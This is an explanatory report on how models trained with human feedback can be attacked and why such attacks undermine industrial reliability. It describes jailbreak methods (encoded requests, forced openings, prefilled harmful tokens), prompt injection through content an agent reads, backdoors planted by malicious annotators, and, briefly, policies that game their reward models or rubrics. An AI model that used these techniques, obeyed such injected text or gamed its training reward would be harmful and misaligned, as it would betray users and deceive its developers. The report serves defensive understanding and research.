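# Adversarial attacks on models trained with human feedback, and their effect on industrial reliability

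## What is RLHF, and at which points can an attacker reach it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model to behave in ways people prefer. People compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the model is then trained to give answers that this second network scores highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, and some version of it shapes how most chat assistants respond.

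An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system err. Spammers evaded learned filters this way in the early 2000s, and a decade later researchers did the same to image classifiers. RLHF involves two neural networks, one that scores answers and one that writes them, and an attacker can try to mislead either. How much an attack matters to a company using such a model depends largely on where the attacker can get in, which depends on how the parts of the training connect.

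### The original recipe

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Some goals, such as a backflip, are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. Contractors watched two clips at a time, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a new behaviour.

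OpenAI later applied the idea to its language model GPT-3, and the resulting InstructGPT set the pattern for the field. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. It starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text but follows instructions inconsistently. In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model was trained to imitate those answers, on about 13,000 prompts in all.

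Next, the model produced between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked each set. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred.

The third step turns these pairs into a reward model: a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, meant to predict how much people will like the answer. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and a score $r$, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

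$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 gives about 88%, and a gap of 4 gives about 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how likely one is to beat the other. Only the difference matters, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose the reward model already scores A two points above B. One more label in favour of A changes little, because the formula already gave that outcome a probability of 88%. A label in favour of B has about 7.4 times as much effect on the gap ($e^2$), in the opposite direction. An attacker's false labels therefore have the most effect where the reward model is confident and right, although honest labels on similar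 pairs counteract them.

Human labelers also often disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some labelers' choices, and the models predicted those labelers' choices 72% of the time and other labelers' choices 70%.

In the last step, policy optimisation, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Its objective is

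$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, and the second is a penalty for differing from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the model before preference training. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the reference model would rarely give. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

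$\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. The optimal policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If one answer scores two points higher than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by about 7.4 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 55 when $\beta = 0.5$. A small $\beta$ therefore amplifies differences in reward, including those caused by the reward model's mistakes.

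RLHF worked well enough to change the industry. Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### What DPO changes

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues observed that the relation between reward and best policy also runs backwards: given a policy, one can compute the reward for which it would be the best answer. That reward is $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, leaving

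$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In plain words, DPO trains the policy directly on the stored pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one and measuring both against the reference model. Nobody fits a reward model, and the policy writes no fresh answers during training. The pairs, the labels and the Bradley-Terry assumption all stay.

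DPO has no separate reward model for an attacker to target, and a false label affects the policy directly. In the full pipeline, a false label must first distort the reward model, and the policy must then learn the error from the reward model's scores on the policy's own answers.

### How training differs now

Few of the leading developers that publish their training recipes still follow the 2022 version as written. (The makers of ChatGPT and Claude have not released full details.) The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version November 2026) traces the changes. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, most of them written by other models, then about a million preference pairs, then a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek's R1 made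 that last kind of training the main part of its recipe. Several 2026 recipes train specialist models, for example in mathematics or coding, and then combine their skills in a single final model.

In the 2026 Interconnects podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert judges that reward models are still in use but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Timbers adds that DPO has been disappearing from the leading recipes, and that preferences enter through the reward instead. He also suspects that fashion explains part of the shift, since Nvidia kept a conventional RLHF stage in one of its Nemotron 3 models and saw large gains from it, so it would be premature to treat the reward model as obsolete.

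Reward now comes from three other sources as well as human labels. The oldest is AI feedback, in which a language model compares the answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the first large documented case, had a model choose the better of two answers using a written principle, then ran RLHF on those choices. Much of the appeal is the low price. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, and a label from a strong model less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. That consistency doesn't protect against an attacker, because a fixed bias stays the same while the attacker looks for it.

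A rubric is a list of written criteria for judging an answer, often drawn up separately for each prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on the individual criteria. The scorer may be a language model, a reward model or a checking program. In one small experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria curated by experts. A commercial model did the grading, which cost about $12 for the whole training run.

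Then there are automatically checkable rewards, for which a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests.

| Source of reward | What assigns the score | Does it rest on a learned judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference pairs | A reward model fitted to the pairs | Yes |
| Preference pairs with DPO | The policy's own probabilities, measured against the reference model | Implicitly |
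| AI feedback | Often a reward model fitted to another model's choices | Yes, often two of them |
| Written rubrics | Usually a language model that checks each criterion | Usually |
| Checkable answers | A program with a known solution or a set of tests | No |

Rubrics are less reliable than they look because, although a person can read the criteria, unlike the inside of a reward model, something still has to decide whether an answer meets them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a strong dependence on the verifier's quality as the drawback of rubrics. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy learns to pass the rubric as the training-time judge applies it, which may differ from what the rubric's writer wanted.

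The word "human" in RLHF is also used more loosely now. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, "RLHF" means reinforcement learning against an existing, publicly downloadable reward model, with no new human labels. The recipe uses that stage for open-ended quality, which no program can check. Across the industry, much of the training in mathematics and code now uses checkable rewards, but learned reward models are still used to assess whether a reply was tactful or a refusal justified.

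### Attacks on inputs and attacks on training data

An adversarial input is one that an attacker chooses to make a trained model err, without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). For language models, the usual examples are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets the model to do something its training or safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, hostile instructions are placed in material that the model reads while working for someone else.

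Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. If the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger is present, it has a backdoor, and it can appear normal in every test that lacks the trigger. An operator can block a known adversarial input before it reaches the model, but a poisoned model's fault is in its weights, so somebody must retrain, repair or replace the model.

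In both cases, the attacker's methods depend on what they know about the model. With a copy of the weights, an attacker can calculate which changes to an input will push the model towards a given answer. Without a copy, they have to try inputs and observe the responses. The distinction is not strict, because jailbreaks computed on open models have also worked on closed ones, according to earlier work cited in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023).

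### Where an attacker could stand

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to the OECD's summary of that taxonomy, the categories for generative models include supply-chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse, and attacks on agents (models that act through tools, such as by sending mail or running code). Under this approach, an attacker can reach a model trained with RLHF at five points.

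The most obvious point of attack is the people who supply the preference data. OpenAI found its contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and screened them for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful text. A competent saboteur would pass such a test. Many developers now buy preference data from vendors, so they may never deal with the individual labelers. Lambert describes a typical small contract as worth around $500,000, with labels arriving in weekly batches over six weeks.

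Rando and Tramèr describe a malicious annotator who writes prompts and marks which of two answers is better, but cannot write the answers or control the scoring once the reward model takes over. The attack requires little technical knowledge and no access to the model's weights. It does assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage. They tested it on a public Anthropic dataset in which the same person wrote the prompt and judged the answers, which makes the attack easier. Under these conditions, an annotator can plant a backdoor by falsifying a modest share of the labels.

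Ordinary users can also supply training data. Many products show a thumbs-up button or ask users to choose between two answers, and some developers train on these responses. InstructGPT's prompts came mainly from customers trying out earlier versions in OpenAI's test interface. OpenAI excluded data from customers' live products and took at most 200 prompts per user ID, which limited how much one account could contribute. Someone who publishes a preference dataset has more control over the data and needs only for a developer to use it.

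The next point of attack is the reward model. If the developer keeps it private, hardly anyone outside the developer's staff can tamper with it, and outsiders cannot even see its scores. *Rufus-Air*, however, used an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which anyone can download and study with full access to the weights. The publisher of such a model has an even better opportunity, because it could build in a fault before releasing the model. Even without a human attacker, a policy will find flaws in its reward model during training, because training pushes it towards higher scores.

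The third point of access is the user's prompt, which is open to anyone with an account, or to anyone at all if a company puts the model on a public website. Attackers can write jailbreaks by hand without knowing the model's internals, though it helps to have patience and an open model to practice on.

Attackers who never talk to the model can still reach it through material that an agent reads. An agent that handles a company's mail reads whatever strangers send, and an agent that writes software reads other people's code and documentation. The attacker could be anyone who sends an email, publishes a web page or submits an invoice as a supplier. They have to guess that an agent will read the text, roughly what it has been asked to do, and which tools it has. These guesses are not hard when the agent is a well-known product used in a standard way.

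The last point of access is a customer's own fine-tuning. Some providers let customers train a model further on their own examples, and anyone with the computing power can do this to a model with downloadable weights. This training adjusts the same weights that preference training adjusted, so it can weaken the behavior the developer trained into the model. A customer might do this deliberately to remove refusals, while a careless customer might do it by accident or train on an attacker's text without noticing. For example, a bank that fine-tunes on transcripts of its customer chats is training on text that its customers wrote. Access to the training set is enough for an attack, even without knowledge of RLHF.

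A company that buys a model sees little of the labelling and reward modelling, which happen at the developer, so it has to trust the result or test it. Prompts, documents and fine-tuning data pass through the company's own systems, where it can screen them, but far more people can reach them there.

### Reliability when someone wants the failure

Engineers use "reliability" in a narrower sense than everyday speech does. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as the probability of performing as required over a given time interval, under given conditions. Those conditions include the mode of operation, stress levels, environment and maintenance. The glossary of SEBoK, the systems engineers' handbook, adds that the function must be explicitly defined, which is hard to do for a general-purpose assistant.

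The concept of reliability developed with hardware, whose parts wear out. Software does not wear out, according to a note in the definition reproduced by arc42, a site on software architecture. Its failures come from faults in requirements, design and implementation, or from changes around it. These failures are random because of the inputs, which determine whether the system ever encounters the faults it contains. This explanation comes from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, quoted in the glossary of Squoring, a software-quality firm. A reliability figure for software therefore depends partly on how people use it.

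A system can have very different failure rates under ordinary use and under attack. Suppose that one ordinary request in a million triggers a certain fault. The chance of getting through 10,000 ordinary requests without triggering it is about 99%. But an attacker who has found such a request will send it deliberately, so the 99% figure doesn't apply. Unlike mechanical wear, an attacker can also learn from failed attempts. Because every copy of a deployed model has the same weights, a spare copy offers much less protection than a spare pump would.

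Errors in the training data can also be either random or malicious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person comparing two clips answers at random. This is a sensible model of fatigue and slips. Random errors fall on both sides, and enough honest labels will outweigh them. A malicious annotator's errors all favor the same outcome, and the annotator can concentrate them on one rare phrase that has no honest labels to outweigh them.

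An engineer could perhaps leave attackers out of the stated conditions for an internal tool that only trusted staff use and that reads only their files. Similarly, a pump rated for clean water is not unreliable because it fails when someone pours sand into it. But a chatbot on a public website routinely meets hostile users, and an agent that reads incoming mail takes in whatever strangers write. Reliability figures measured only on well-meaning input do not apply to the conditions in which these systems will run.

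## Why does preference training leave a model open to adversarial input?

Small, deliberate changes to an input can make a very accurate neural network fail. Neural networks had this weakness long before RLHF, and both the language model and the reward model used in RLHF have it too. RLHF also leaves the language model open to attack because it makes bad answers rarer without removing them, and because it trains the model mostly on situations that the model's own answers create.

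### Small changes that add up

Much of the early evidence came from images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took correctly classified pictures and looked for the smallest change to each that would make the network give a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every picture and network they tried. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the change averaged less than 1% of a pixel's possible range, a difference people can hardly see.

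Random noise did much less damage than deliberate changes. When the researchers added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, a network still identified 51% correctly. It identified none correctly when the changes were deliberate, although those changes were much fainter. Testing with random noise can therefore miss the weakness. The weakness was also not limited to one network, since some of the altered pictures fooled networks with a different design and networks trained on a separate set of pictures.

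Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each value by at most $\epsilon$ raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. If the weights have average size $m$, the total rises by

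$$\epsilon\, m\, n$$

Each change stays as small as before, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs. For example, if a model had 10,000 inputs with weights of size 0.1, changes of 0.01 that all push the total the same way would move it by 10. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.1.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though more complicated than a weighted sum, behave enough like one for the same reasoning to apply. A quick attack they built on this idea made one deep network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits. However, according to later measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), a network's response bends more often on the way from an image to its adversarial version than in a random direction. Many small changes can still add up in such a network, but it is wrong to treat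 its response as a straight line.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proposed a geometric explanation instead. For a synthetic dataset with many dimensions, they proved a limit on how far the average input can be from the nearest error, given the classifier's overall error rate. The limit applies to any model, so even a tiny error rate on that dataset puts a mistake close to most inputs. They hoped the result would help explain adversarial examples in real images, whose geometry is much more complex.

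A third explanation is that the vulnerability comes from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as useful if it correlates with the correct label, and as non-robust if a small permitted change to the input can destroy or reverse that correlation. Training for accuracy rewards robust and non-robust features equally. To show that non-robust features carry real information, the researchers altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, every label in the new dataset looked wrong. Yet a new network trained on it classified 43.7% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes and 95.3% for normal training.

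This would explain why the same altered picture can fool several networks, since they would have learned the same brittle patterns from similar data. But it's probably not the whole explanation, and Ilyas and colleagues allowed for other causes in a footnote. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful such patterns are, arguing that a truly useful feature should also help a network learn good general representations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes what it calls adversarial bugs, which exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights and involve no predictive feature.

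Standard RLHF does nothing to remove these causes, whichever mix of them is right. The reward model is trained on people's choices between ordinary pairs of answers, so a pattern that predicts those choices well lowers its training error just as much whether or not the pattern fails under attack.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go is a good test of whether the problem goes away as systems become more capable, because the best Go programs play far above human level and already train by playing against an opponent.

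KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. With less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, the opponent won more than 97% of games against a version that searched deeply enough to be superhuman. Amateurs could beat this opponent, but it beat KataGo by steering it into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo then failed to defend. More search helped only partly, as the opponent still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack also works on five other strong Go programs.

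KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the retrained program and two defences of their own. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But after the attacker was trained further against it, using 8% of the compute used for the defence, the attacker's win rate rose to 92%.

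Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which the attacker and defender took turns improving. The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute still beat it in 81% of games at a moderate level of search. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a quite different design, did not remove the weakness either.

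The defences did make attacks harder. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that a new attacker won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, but only 27% when it searched 65,536. However, the defended networks didn't learn the general idea. Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, which a novice can learn to handle after a short explanation.

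Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play leaves game-playing programs open to attack. A program that only plays opponents like itself rarely encounters the positions that a very different opponent would create. RLHF has a similar gap, because the policy learns from its own answers to prompts that the developer chose.

### Why RLHF makes bad answers rare but not impossible

A short derivation shows why the best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. For a single prompt $x$, define

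$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The policy affects only the last term. A divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

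The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is positive for any finite reward, however low, so any answer that was possible under the reference model remains possible under the best policy. Language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, so the best policy can produce practically any text unless the operator excludes unlikely tokens during generation.

How much remains depends on two quantities. If a prompt has one good and one bad answer, and the good one scores $\Delta$ higher, then

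$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{bad})}{\pi^*(\text{good})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{bad})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{good})}\; e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

An attacker can try to raise the reference model's odds of a bad answer, to shrink the reward gap, or to do both. The figures in this example are invented, with $\beta = 1$:

| Prompt | Bad answer under the reference model | Reward gap | Bad answer after RLHF |
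|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 20% | 4 | 0.5% |
| Prompt that makes the bad answer a natural continuation | 90% | 4 | 14% |
| The same, in a form that preference training did not cover | 90% | 1 | 77% |

In the first row, the reference odds of a bad answer are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing by $e^4$, about 55, gives odds of 0.0046, or a probability of about 0.5%. That would look like a success in most tests, but someone who sends the plain request 200 times has about a 60% chance of getting at least one bad answer, and someone with a better prompt doesn't need to repeat it.

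The example is simplified in important ways. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 4 would reduce the probability of the bad answer in the first row to about one in $10^{18}$, too low for it ever to appear in practice. A smaller $\beta$ amplifies an existing gap, but if the gap is zero, no value of $\beta$ suppresses the bad answer. Real training also stops well short of the ideal solution and uses a limited set of prompts. For a prompt outside that set, the "reward gap" is best understood as the gap implied by how far the finished policy has moved from the reference model, the same quantity that DPO uses in place of a reward model. The derivation doesn't determine how large that gap will be on unfamiliar input. It depends on how the training generalises, which has to be tested by experiment.

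### Competing objectives and unfamiliar prompts

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work, and they correspond roughly to the two quantities in the formula.

Wei and colleagues call one reason competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets refusal against the other two. They trace this conflict to the training objective. InstructGPT's objective includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, known as the reference model, and a term that preserves the model's skill at predicting ordinary text, so the training always traded some safety for fidelity to what the model had learned before. The attacker's prompt makes a bad answer more likely under the reference model.

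The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request written in a form it never learned to refuse. The reward gap shrinks for such requests.

To test the first idea, Wei and colleagues used 32 harmful requests to compare attacks on GPT-4 with near-copies that lacked the element thought to make them work. When the prompt told GPT-4 to begin with words that a refusal rarely follows, it gave a disallowed answer 22% of the time, compared with 6% when it was told to begin with a neutral greeting. Instructions to avoid the usual wording of a refusal worked 25% of the time, and the same instructions in reverse never did. With 32 requests, 22% is only seven answers and 6% is two, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain, but both are in the direction the theory predicts.

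To test mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues put the requests into a standard computer encoding of text. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave disallowed answers to 34% of the requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read it, and gave disallowed answers to 3%. Greater capability created the vulnerability in this case, so they doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem. They argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

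In their tests, Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because targeted training had taught it to refuse harmful role play. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks succeeded. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) combines attack methods that a model resists individually, and reports that the results support the mismatch explanation.

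Wei and colleagues studied commercial models without seeing the training data, so they could confirm their explanations only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still said the specific reasons for these failures were not sufficiently understood.

If jailbreaks simply exploit gaps in the training data, models trained on the same data should fail on the same prompts. Chang, Kuo and colleagues tested this in a more controlled experiment, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026). They pretrained small models on 25 data recipes, using three random seeds per recipe, and gave each pretrained model the same safety training twice with different seeds, which produced 150 models. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt.

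Two models from the same pretraining run had very similar weak points, with a correlation of 0.984. When only the pretraining seed differed, the correlation fell to 0.811. Changing the data recipe as well lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779. So some prompts are dangerous for nearly all of these models, which fits the idea of shared gaps. But much of the remaining variation comes from chance in pretraining, which neither of Wei and colleagues' explanations predicts. This variation looks more like the "bugs" found in image classifiers, which are blind spots specific to one set of weights.

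In the experiment, the most effective of 91 attack templates remained the most effective after a new pretraining run only 27% of the time. The models had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and the pattern may change with size. If it holds in larger models, a company can't assume that last year's jailbreak tests describe this year's model, even if the supplier changed only the random seed.

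### Safety training that acts mostly on the first few words

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training can therefore make a harmful answer less likely in many ways. It could make harmful content less likely wherever it appears in an answer, or it could make only harmful openings unlikely and leave the probabilities of the tokens that follow unchanged.

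Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changed the first few words of a model's replies, and that these words could account for most of its apparent safety. They studied Llama 2 and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters. The safety-trained Llama model began its reply with one of two stock phrases of refusal or apology on 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. The researchers then forced the base models, which had no safety training, to start with similar phrases. The base Llama model's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, because text that opens like a refusal usually continues as one.

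Researchers compared models with and without preference training token by token on harmful answers. The two differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer themselves, the trained models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%. This may explain why several seemingly unrelated attacks work, since each gets the model past its usual opening. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the opening tokens most. After six training steps on 100 such examples, the attack success rate on the Llama chat model rose from 1.5% to 87.9%.

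The RLHF objective does not require this shallowness. If the reward model scores an answer that starts harmfully and then stops above one that continues, the ideal policy would also stop. Training rarely produces that policy. Qi and colleagues point out that the reward model only scores answers the policy writes, and a policy that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes the beginning of a harmful answer. It is therefore rarely trained to recover from one, just as KataGo rarely trained against strange opponents. Supervised examples don't teach this recovery either, because people seldom write an answer that begins by helping and then refuses.

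Two later papers partly attribute the problem to how language models learn from sequences. According to *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO all send stronger training signals to early tokens than to late ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives this effect from a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. Once a refusal has started, the model already gives the rest of it a high probability. The training signal for a token shrinks as its probability approaches 100%, so a token already at 99% produces almost no signal.

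*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models carry information about harm deep into an answer, even when it does not change what they write next. This revises the idea that safety ends after a few words. The experimenters inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers and examined the models' internal signals at that point. The signals distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so more clearly the longer the answer ran.

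Different training can also extend the effect of safety training deeper into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the preference pairs in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly over the whole answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before committing to a decision, and the effect of the safety training is spread over that assessment. Shallowness therefore seems to be a result of common training methods that developers can at least partly correct.

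### Is there always a prompt that works?

RLHF leaves a model with some probability of giving bad answers. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, this is enough for an attack to exist.

They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

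The weight $\alpha$ is the bad source's share before anyone enters a prompt. Each sentence has a behaviour score from $-1$ to $+1$, and the bad source's average score must be at or below some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. The two sources must also remain distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence from the bad source must, on average, add at least a fixed amount $d$ of evidence for the bad source over the good one. Wolf and colleagues call this amount $\beta$, but this report uses $d$ to avoid confusion with the $\beta$ in RLHF.

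A prompt in the style of the bad source works as evidence about which source is writing, and every sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad source by about $e^d$. The theorem states that some prompt with a length of

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$.

The length of the attack grows only with the logarithm of the bad source's rarity, so making that source rarer gives defenders little protection. For a bad source with a weight of one in a billion, $d = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives an attack of about five sentences. If better training makes the source a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs fewer than two more sentences. Choosing the best of several sampled answers doesn't help much, because it adds only the logarithm of the number of samples. A fixed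 system prompt that encourages good behaviour helps more, because the length of the attack has to grow in proportion to the length of the prompt.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They could not isolate a bad source inside it, so they fine-tuned a second model to show the unwanted behaviour and used its text as prompts. The chat model changed its behaviour after about three sentences, close to their prediction. $d$ was about five times as large for the chat model as for the base model. They conjecture that RLHF might make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

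The theorem's assumptions are stronger than they may appear. Any probability distribution can be written as a mixture, but the theorem needs a component that behaves badly after every possible prompt and always stays easy to tell apart from the rest. A real model might not contain one. The mixture also treats a user's hostile text as evidence of how the model will continue, whereas a chat model can in principle learn to keep the user's words separate from its own role. The experiments used traits such as agreeableness, which are much easier to elicit than compliance with a dangerous request that the model has been trained to refuse.

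The theorem also proves only that an adversarial prompt exists. It covers the next sentence of the reply, not a long and useful harmful answer, and it assumes nobody limits the length of the prompt or screens it. Wolf and colleagues note that a length limit could in theory act as a guardrail. Where the theorem's assumptions hold, it shows that making a behaviour very unlikely in normal use does not put it out of an attacker's reach.

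### How much protection does preference training give?

Safety training still reduces harmful answers. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the Llama model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of plain requests, and the safety-trained version gave none. On one view, preference training makes models more robust, and the remaining gap is a matter of degree that better training can narrow.

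Early results seemed to show that fine-tuning a model to avoid toxic output also helped protect it against attack. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used the best automated text attacks then available to make models produce toxic words. The strongest attack succeeded in 61% of cases against LLaMA, a chat model with no specific safety training, but in only 8% against Vicuna, a version fine-tuned to avoid such output.

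Carlini and colleagues then tested the attacks on cases where brute-force search had already found a successful input, and the attacks failed to find it. The low success rate was therefore weak evidence of Vicuna's robustness. Attacks that calculate how to change an input are hard to apply to text, because tokens can't be adjusted in tiny steps as pixels can. The researchers easily succeeded in attacking models that also accept images, and they conjectured that better text attacks would also succeed easily.

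Better text attacks did follow, and more recent evidence that training can narrow the gap takes them into account. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a form of DPO in which the model trains against a second model that learns to attack it. The researchers ran established attacks directly against the finished model, so that the attacks could adjust to it. The success rates of two methods that write readable prompts fell from 45.0% and 48.8% against the original model to 7.2% and 10.0%. The rate for a third method, which uses the model's weights to calculate its prompts, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%.

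Preference training itself produced these large improvements, without an outside filter, but they were uneven. The training focused on readable prompts, and it protected least against the attack that least resembled them, much as KataGo's defences worked best against opponents it had already faced. Even at the lowest of these rates, roughly one harmful request in fourteen got through.

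## Can people who supply training data corrupt the model?

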